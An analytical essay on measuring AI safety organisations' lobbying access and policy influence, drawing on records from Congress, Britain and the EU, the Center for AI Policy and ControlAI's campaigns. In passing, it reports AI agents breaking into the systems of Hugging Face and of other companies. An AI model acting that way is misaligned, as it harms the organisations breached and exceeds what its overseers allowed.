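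Organisations can also help bring cases. The Tech Justice Law Project helped represent a Florida mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, which let much of the case proceed. A party's lawyer chooses the claims and evidence, so she can shape a ruling more directly than the author of an amicus brief can. Few AI safety organisations have done this kind of work. Lawsuits usually need someone who has already suffered harm, so they are hard to use for groups that mostly want to prevent future disasters.

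### State capitals, London and Brussels

State governments offer many more points of access. According to Legis1, 38 states enacted AI laws in 2025. But each state has its own definition of lobbying and its own forms, and few publish anything like the lists of bill sponsors that were so informative about California's SB 1047 and SB 53. A national ranking of access to state governments would therefore partly reflect differences in their disclosure laws.

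British departments regularly publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, with the month or date and a short purpose such as "to discuss AI policy". Unlike American lobbying reports, these lists name the minister. But they contain little about meetings with political advisers and most civil servants, and Britain's register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for clients, not organisations that lobby for themselves. Such lists tend to miss contacts like CLTR's presentation to the Prime Minister's AI advisers in 2023, which was perhaps the most useful access any AI safety organisation had before the summit.

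Organisations in the EU Transparency Register report their yearly spending, the number of people who lobby for them and the laws that interest them. The register is especially useful because it is linked to records of meetings, so researchers can see which officials met which think tanks and companies. European commissioners, their close staff and senior officials publish their meetings with registered organisations, and in 2025 the Commission extended this to more junior managers. Spending is harder to compare, because organisations estimate it themselves and many report only a range. The register also does not cover the specialists who drafted the Code of Practice, and the most valuable contact on the Code took place in workshops.

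### Whom historians credit

When records are poor, researchers can rely on people who have spent years studying each decision. *Interest group influence on US policy change*, a 2012 article by the political scientist Matt Grossmann, draws on 268 histories of American domestic policy, covering 14 issue areas from 1945 to 2004. Grossmann used them to compile a list of 790 significant policy changes, including laws, executive actions and court rulings, and recorded what the historians thought had caused each one.

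Historians credited interest groups in 385 of the 790 cases, or about 49 per cent. They credited groups with changes in every branch of government, though the amount of credit varied by period and subject. They most often mentioned influence through general support and lobbying by advocacy organisations. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Grossmann's later book names the AFL-CIO (the main American federation of unions), the NAACP, the US Conference of Mayors and the American Civil Liberties Union as the most influential groups since 1945.

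This list is relevant to access to courts because the NAACP and the Civil Liberties Union have long records of bringing lawsuits. All four groups are old and have either large memberships or members who hold public office. AI safety organisations have none of these advantages yet. They look more like the small expert groups that Hall and Deardorff's theory would favour, which depend on legislators and officials wanting their help.

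The 49 per cent is not a success rate. Grossmann started from changes that happened, so the figure can't show how many groups tried and failed. It also leaves out blocked proposals. In Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), he compares his work with a study that matched groups' positions with policy outcomes. The average group in that study favoured 54 changes and opposed 94. It got its way on 74 per cent of those it opposed and barely more than half of those it favoured. Taking that as a half, its overall rate was:

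(94 × 0.74 + 54 × 0.5) / 148 ≈ 0.65

About 70 of its 97 successes came from changes that didn't happen, so a list of enacted policies would include none of them. It would also leave out the groups that fought the federal ban on state AI laws.

The two studies also disagreed about which groups mattered. In the comparison of positions with outcomes, the positions of business groups predicted policy better than those of unions and advocacy groups. Grossmann objected that the comparison included only two of the 28 advocacy groups that historians credited most often, and no environmental, consumer or civil-rights groups. But historians may give too much credit to groups with a dramatic story and good archives, and overlook others, such as a trade association that quietly changed a definition.

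Grossmann's method measures attributed influence, but the historians he relied on had more time than participants do and usually less at stake. His finding is a reason not to dismiss any of the three branches. But the histories end in 2004, long before AI safety organisations began to lobby, and historians of AI policy will need years to produce anything similar.

### From Biden to Trump

Under Biden, people close to AI safety organisations probably had their best access in the executive branch. Matheny, Buchanan and Alstott all worked in the White House, and the Commerce Department set up an institute to test models. That changed after January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, publicly attacked the AI safety network.

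Lobbying reports would hardly show the loss of access to the executive after the 2024 election, because that access was mostly through people inside the government, whom the reports don't cover. In the third quarter of 2024, while Biden was still in office, Americans for Responsible Innovation listed only the House and the Senate as bodies it had lobbied, even for its work on the Commerce Department's budget. One of its two lobbyists had been Senator Amy Klobuchar's chief of staff, and the other had worked for both a Senate committee and the White House budget office. A researcher who used such reports to measure access to the executive would find none before or after the election and might conclude that nothing had changed.

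By late 2026, AI safety organisations' best-documented access was to Congress, through lobbyists and fellows, and to state legislatures. Companies had more access to the executive. According to UA.News, OpenAI reported contacts with the White House, the Small Business Administration and the Departments of Commerce and State in the third quarter. Anthropic reported contacts with the White House in the second quarter, despite its quarrel with the administration, and its executives joined the September pact.

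Some of that contact was probably unwelcome. According to Infobae, the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas asking about security incidents and privacy. OpenAI also discussed cybersecurity tests with officials after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. A company that has just caused an incident will talk to the government more often, but that is not a sign of successful lobbying.

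Some routes into the executive remained open after the change of president. Horizon has had fellows at the Defense and Commerce Departments, and the Washington Examiner reports that many fellows receive offers of permanent government jobs. Career officials who met AI safety researchers under Biden may still call them, but it is impossible to say how often without visitor logs or documents released on request. AI safety organisations have probably lost some access to the White House, but how much is unknown.

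### What a fair comparison would need

Suppose that in one year an organisation meets congressional staff 40 times and agency officials 60 times, and files two court briefs. If public records capture 30 per cent of the congressional meetings, 5 per cent of the agency meetings and both briefs, a researcher will find 12 congressional meetings, 3 agency meetings and 2 briefs. Congress will look like the organisation's main route to government, although most of its meetings were with agencies. If the government then stops publishing meeting logs, the recorded number of agency meetings will fall to 0, even if the real number has doubled.

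Dividing each recorded number by the share captured would correct this, but nobody knows the shares. It would be better to study the same organisations over the same months for every branch and collect the evidence directly. The organisations could open their calendars to a researcher under a promise of confidentiality. The researcher could check the calendars with a random sample of congressional offices and agency teams, since organisations may remember mainly the meetings that went well. The study would also have to include AI companies, because without them there would be no way to tell whether 60 agency meetings is a lot.

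A researcher measuring access would need to separate kinds of contact. An official's request for advice on a draft, a courtesy visit and a subpoena are all different. Court briefs should be counted separately, because anyone can file one. Seniority and timing also matter. An hour with the person writing an export rule, in the week she writes it, may be worth more than a year of meetings with offices that have no say in it.

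Refused meeting requests are the hardest data on access to collect, because no government publishes them, but they are probably the most useful. If an organisation gets 20 of the 25 meetings it requests at the Commerce Department and 30 of the 200 it requests in Congress, it has more meetings in Congress but better access to Commerce.

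## Influence as reported by participants, critics and the organisations

Refused meetings and private conversations leave few records, so researchers often ask the people involved. Their answers measure attributed influence, meaning how much influence they say an organisation had. A congressional aide may be the only person in a position to know why a clause changed, but she may be mistaken or have a reason to keep quiet.

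Aides notice some kinds of influence more than others. An aide who receives a ready-made amendment will remember the lobbyist who sent it, but she is less likely to remember the report that made her senator care about the subject a year earlier. A survey of aides will therefore tend to overstate the influence of lobbying groups relative to that of research institutes. People also like to think they made up their own minds, so they understate outside influence of every kind.

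### Reputation surveys and rankings

Andrew Rich and Kent Weaver counted newspaper mentions of think tanks. Rich also surveyed congressional staff and journalists in the 1990s and asked them to rate think tanks. Heritage and Brookings, two of the most-cited think tanks in the newspaper count, were also among the highest rated for influence. Both results may reflect real influence, or the respondents may have given high ratings to the names they knew. Some of the journalists may have helped make those names familiar through their own reporting.

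A survey could reduce this problem by asking about specific decisions. Respondents would find it harder to rely on reputation when answering "Which outside groups gave you information that changed this bill?" than "How influential is RAND?" The researcher could also include an invented think tank among the organisations to be rated. If 15 per cent of respondents called it influential, a good part of the other ratings would probably be guesswork too.

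Rankings have the same weakness on a larger scale. The best known is the Global Go To Think Tank Index from the University of Pennsylvania, which ranks think tanks worldwide on more than a dozen criteria. Abelson reports that scholars widely regard its rankings as arbitrary and impressionistic. He adds that it overstates the number of think tanks by including many organisations that aren't think tanks, and that its methods should be far more transparent. The think tanks at the top are usually the largest and richest, and they use their rank to raise more money. That money can pay for publicity, which may help them keep their rank the next year.

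### Experts and journalists on company influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports 17 expert interviews, held in January and February 2024, about the influence of companies, rather than policy organisations, on AI policy. The study concerns regulatory capture, which the researchers define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of company influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academics in 10 and the management of information in nine.

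These numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up. They don't show how much any channel changed policy, or that agenda-setting mattered more than advocacy. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which were most relevant, which probably affected the answers.

Only two of the 17 interviews were with current or former congressional staff. Most of the others were with academics and people at think tanks or advocacy groups. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. This excluded the companies' own accounts, but many interviewees worked for organisations that compete with companies for policymakers' attention. Like the campaigners in Dür's example from European trade policy, they had reason to see their rivals as powerful.

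Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They mainly worried that it might do so in future and leave the country with weak rules or none. They would also have found it hard to agree on what capture looked like, because together they named 14 public-interest goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews.

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* summarises a newer study, in which researchers at four universities analysed 100 news stories from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases that fitted 27 established patterns of "corporate capture". One of the most common patterns was trying to influence officials with a narrative, usually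 that regulation stifles innovation. Another was breaking laws on competition, privacy, copyright or labour, or interpreting them in contentious ways.

News stories don't depend on anyone's memory, but they cover only what journalists notice. Journalists are more likely to report a public threat to leave Europe than an email about a definition. The researchers also count an attempt to influence officials as a case whether or not it persuaded any of them. They say they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

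A similar analysis of coverage of AI safety organisations would be useful. Stories about donors who pay for fellows in congressional offices would supply many cases, but the number of cases would be equally poor evidence that policy had changed.

### The Center for AI Policy

Organisations also report on themselves. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) opened in June 2023 to lobby Congress for strict AI safety laws. In under two years, with at most ten full-time staff, it recorded 406 congressional meetings, 20 events, 46 news media appearances and 14 research papers.

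In April 2024 CAIP published a model bill, which it later revised to rely more on private auditors and appeal more to Republicans. The revised bill would have required audits of the most advanced AI systems and allowed a new government office to block a release if an audit was unsatisfactory. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills by members of Congress. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have paid for ways to check the customers of laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. Three congressional offices quoted CAIP's support in their press releases, which shows that they found the support useful, but not that it won them any votes.

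CAIP's best claim to influence is that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. One kind of edit would have kept safety officials financially independent. If the offices would not have made these changes themselves, CAIP influenced the content of the bills. But none of the three bills became law. Outsiders also can't compare the drafts, because CAIP never named the offices, which would have broken Washington lobbying conventions.

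By May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left and needed about $133,000 a month. Its director appealed for donations and described its work as extremely important and successful. After CAIP closed later that year, a former staff member wrote that nobody really knew what impact it had had, although there were some clear positives. The contrast resembles the one Abelson found among think-tank directors, but these two accounts came from different people.

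The former employee blamed the closure partly on CAIP's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, and partly on funders who set too high a standard for advocacy. Several funders had turned CAIP down without offering specific criticisms, and some had heard from third parties that it was not a good use of money. In effect, those funders were judging CAIP by its reputation, using opinions that nobody had published. The third parties may have been well informed, but CAIP had no way to answer them.

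### ControlAI's signatures

ControlAI, the London group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, has a result that is easier to check. Its staff brief politicians individually and ask them to sign a public statement. Signatories note that experts and company leaders regard the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

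The campaign started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures.

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives a total of 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, but this covers several countries. ControlAI also claims to have briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Most of these were probably staff, since another count from spring 2026 lists 18 members of Congress.

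That count comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare a conflict of interest. They compared the British campaign with eight others and concluded that it was the fastest or among the fastest. Their figures support this less clearly without the devolved legislatures, which the three other campaigns in this table did not count.

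| Campaign | Period | MPs and peers gained per year | MPs gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | 70 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge (an EU referendum) | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask (a climate change law) | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

If only MPs are counted, ControlAI gained supporters about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two campaigns. But ControlAI had only about three people briefing politicians, who knew far less about superintelligence than about Europe or the climate. The Big Ask also had an easier task, because it only asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little.

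The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, so laws can follow campaigns that collect many signatures. But lgonza chose well-known, relatively successful campaigns. To find out how often signatures lead to laws, a researcher would also need to study campaigns that collected as many signatures and failed.

ControlAI reports that about half the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign went on to sign. That rate may not hold for politicians in general, because those who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation.

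### Whether signatures and debates show an effect

In little more than a year, 112 British politicians signed ControlAI's warning. ControlAI's supporters argue that this disproved the prediction of many people in AI policy that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. CAIP had found that when it raised a ban on superintelligence, congressional staff tended to stare blankly and end the meeting quickly. The signatures are good evidence that extinction was not a taboo subject in Britain.

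Sceptics answer that signing takes little commitment. When there were 112 signatories, only about 35 were MPs, out of 650 in the Commons. A motion dated 3 February on the dangers of AI chatbots had signatures from 33 MPs, so ControlAI may mostly have found MPs who were already uneasy about AI. One sceptic looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found that only Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, had spoken publicly about superintelligence. For the other four, the sceptic found either no comments on AI or comments on matters such as deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate.

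The two sides also disagree about two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. ControlAI claims in its *2025 Impact report* to have "sparked" them, while lgonza writes at one point that they "followed" the campaign. The weaker word, "followed", is safer unless the peers who asked for the debates explain why. Two debates are also not many, since peers debate several subjects every working day.

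The signatories' later actions are better evidence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment, drafted with the group's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that on 8 September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). In November Lake was preparing to lead a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI.

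A ban is a much bigger request than the one in the original statement, so these actions partly answer the sceptics' objection. MPs might have acted without any campaign, because AI agents had broken into real companies' systems that summer. But Sobel was already working with ControlAI in March, before those incidents became public. The group therefore has a fairly strong claim to have influenced his bill, and a weaker claim to have influenced the 70 people who backed it.

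### From a meeting to a law

The claims of CAIP and ControlAI can be arranged by how far each got.

| Step | CAIP in Congress | ControlAI in Britain | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 406 | More than 160 by May 2026 | Mainly the organisations and the people they met |
| Public statement | Three offices quoted its endorsements | 125 signatories by May 2026 | Anyone |
| Legislative text | Edits to three draft bills | Help with an amendment, and a whole bill | For CAIP, only those involved; for ControlAI, anyone can read the texts |
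| Vote | The three bills did not pass | Second reading of the bill set for 13 November 2026 | Anyone |
| Law | None | None | Anyone |

Public evidence of CAIP's influence stops before the drafting stage, because outsiders cannot see its edits. For ControlAI, the evidence extends to a published bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Burnham's government does not support that bill and has also rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI. It adds that bills from individual members rarely become law. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described Lake's debate as the first of its kind, which suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill five days earlier.

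In Britain ministers control most of what becomes law, and most of the people who signed were not ministers. lgonza found at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one such meeting. ControlAI instead had access to backbench MPs and peers, who can put pressure on a government but seldom pass a law against its wishes.

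The evidence of influence is more limited in the United States. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI, which he runs, had shared a draft ban with congressional offices in both parties. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Both bills went to committee and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

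Sanders and Casar, like Sobel, would restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence. But they would also pause all advanced AI development until a new government department had written safety rules, while Miotti wants other AI development to continue. ControlAI may or may not have contributed some of the text, and comparing its draft with the two bills would be a good way to find out.

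### Whether advocacy made strong laws more likely

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (end of 2024), Leicht doubted that two years of safety advocacy had made comprehensive legislation by 2028 much more likely. Advocates had raised awareness, but he thought medium-sized harms from AI would probably have done so anyway before it became seriously dangerous. The campaign for California's SB 1047 had also failed and left an organised opposition.

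Leicht also thought that acting early had drawbacks. Rules against future dangers create paperwork now and bring benefits later, which makes them unpopular. Vivid warnings can damage the credibility of the people who give them. Some officials came to expect AI-assisted biological weapons sooner than the evidence justified, and Leicht believed that advocates lost credibility when later tests suggested the risk was still limited. He conceded that his argument is weaker if AI could become dangerous suddenly, without smaller disasters first.

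CAIP's leaders concluded from the same period that there had been too little advocacy, not too much. They thought that Congress had been ready to listen in spring 2023, and that AI safety organisations lost the opportunity because they had neither a finished bill nor enough lobbyists to promote one.

Later events complicate both accounts. California and New York have passed AI safety laws, although companies and trade associations weakened them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) describes three serious federal proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced AI tested, and would let the government block dangerous models. CAIP had asked for something similar before it closed. But others had proposed licensing in 2023, and the similarity doesn't show that anyone in Congress was using CAIP's text.

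The proposals also fit Leicht's prediction that harm would attract attention by itself. They followed a summer of incidents and an election in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. A strong law is still far from certain. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, or 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto.

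The best reply to Leicht uses his own example of success, the government institutes for testing AI, which built expertise and credibility with little opposition. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AI safety organisations probably influenced the staffing and focus of the taskforce from which that institute grew. If so, their work in 2023 helped produce a warning that the prime minister took seriously three years later.

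This reply defends the advocates who helped to build institutions better than it defends those who pushed for binding rules. Leicht expected the coalition against SB 1047 to return stronger at the next attempt. His argument will look better if that coalition defeats the three federal proposals, and CAIP's argument will look better if Congress passes one of them.

### Judging organisations that rarely win

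"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" (2011), by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, addresses how funders should decide whether to renew a grant when they can't wait for a law to pass. Teles and Schmitt argue that the result of a single campaign depends too much on events and opponents to show how good the campaigners were. They advise funders to judge the organisation over many campaigns, including how well it adapts and what knowledgeable people in its field think of it. They also advise funders to expect a few large successes to make up for many failures, as investors in new companies do.

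Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose an excellent organisation wins 5 per cent of its campaigns and a poor one wins 1 per cent. The chance of winning nothing in ten independent campaigns is:

excellent organisation: 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

poor organisation: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

If a funder initially thinks an organisation has a 0.5 chance of being excellent, ten defeats would lower that chance to 0.4. Sixty defeats would lower it to about 0.08, but hardly any AI policy organisation has run 60 campaigns.

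CAIP existed for about two years, mostly during a Congress that passed unusually few bills, so its failure to get laws passed was weak evidence against it. Its hiring mistakes and the early departure of two founding members were stronger evidence, because they affected its ability to run the next campaign. The funders may have been right to refuse funding. But Teles and Schmitt's approach relies on informed opinion, and funders have reasons to keep their criticisms private, so small donors seldom hear the opinions that would help them most.

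Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, is more useful for a single claim. The evaluator writes out how the work was supposed to lead to the result, collects evidence for each step, and considers what else could have caused the result. The evaluator then looks for more evidence where the account is weakest and revises it. Process tracing uses similar evidence, but contribution analysis starts from the organisation's own plan.

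One claim is that ControlAI helped to put AI safety at the top of Britain's agenda for its G20 presidency in 2027. ControlAI planned to brief politicians, who would then press the government. The first steps happened. ControlAI had briefed many politicians by September 2026, and the letter to Burnham asked him to use the presidency to seek an international agreement. In late November he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda.

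The link between the letter and that promise is much weaker. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham based his warning on conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. A cyberattack had also hit the Department for Work and Pensions. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Burnham did not take over until July. His four proposed guardrails also don't include the ban the letter requested. The evaluator should therefore ask the officials who planned the presidency when they first discussed AI and whether the letter came up. For now she could conclude that ControlAI may have contributed, but couldn't say how much.

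### Who gains from exaggeration and from secrecy

Critics, like fundraisers, have a reason to overstate an organisation's influence. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of regulatory capture, because the accusations seem to serve the accusers' interests. When an organisation and its critics agree that it is powerful, their agreement may not be independent confirmation, because both may be relying on the same list of meetings.

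Others gain from hiding influence. A legislator would rather present a clause as her own idea than as a lobbyist's, and an organisation that embarrasses her by claiming credit may not get another meeting. American charities can lose their tax-exempt status if they lobby too much, so they have a reason to describe their work as education. Companies that have weakened a law may prefer to call the result a sensible compromise.

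Some of these reasons weaken with time. The three congressional offices that accepted CAIP's edits may have less reason to keep their drafts secret now that CAIP has closed. Those drafts would be better evidence of influence than the count of 406 meetings.
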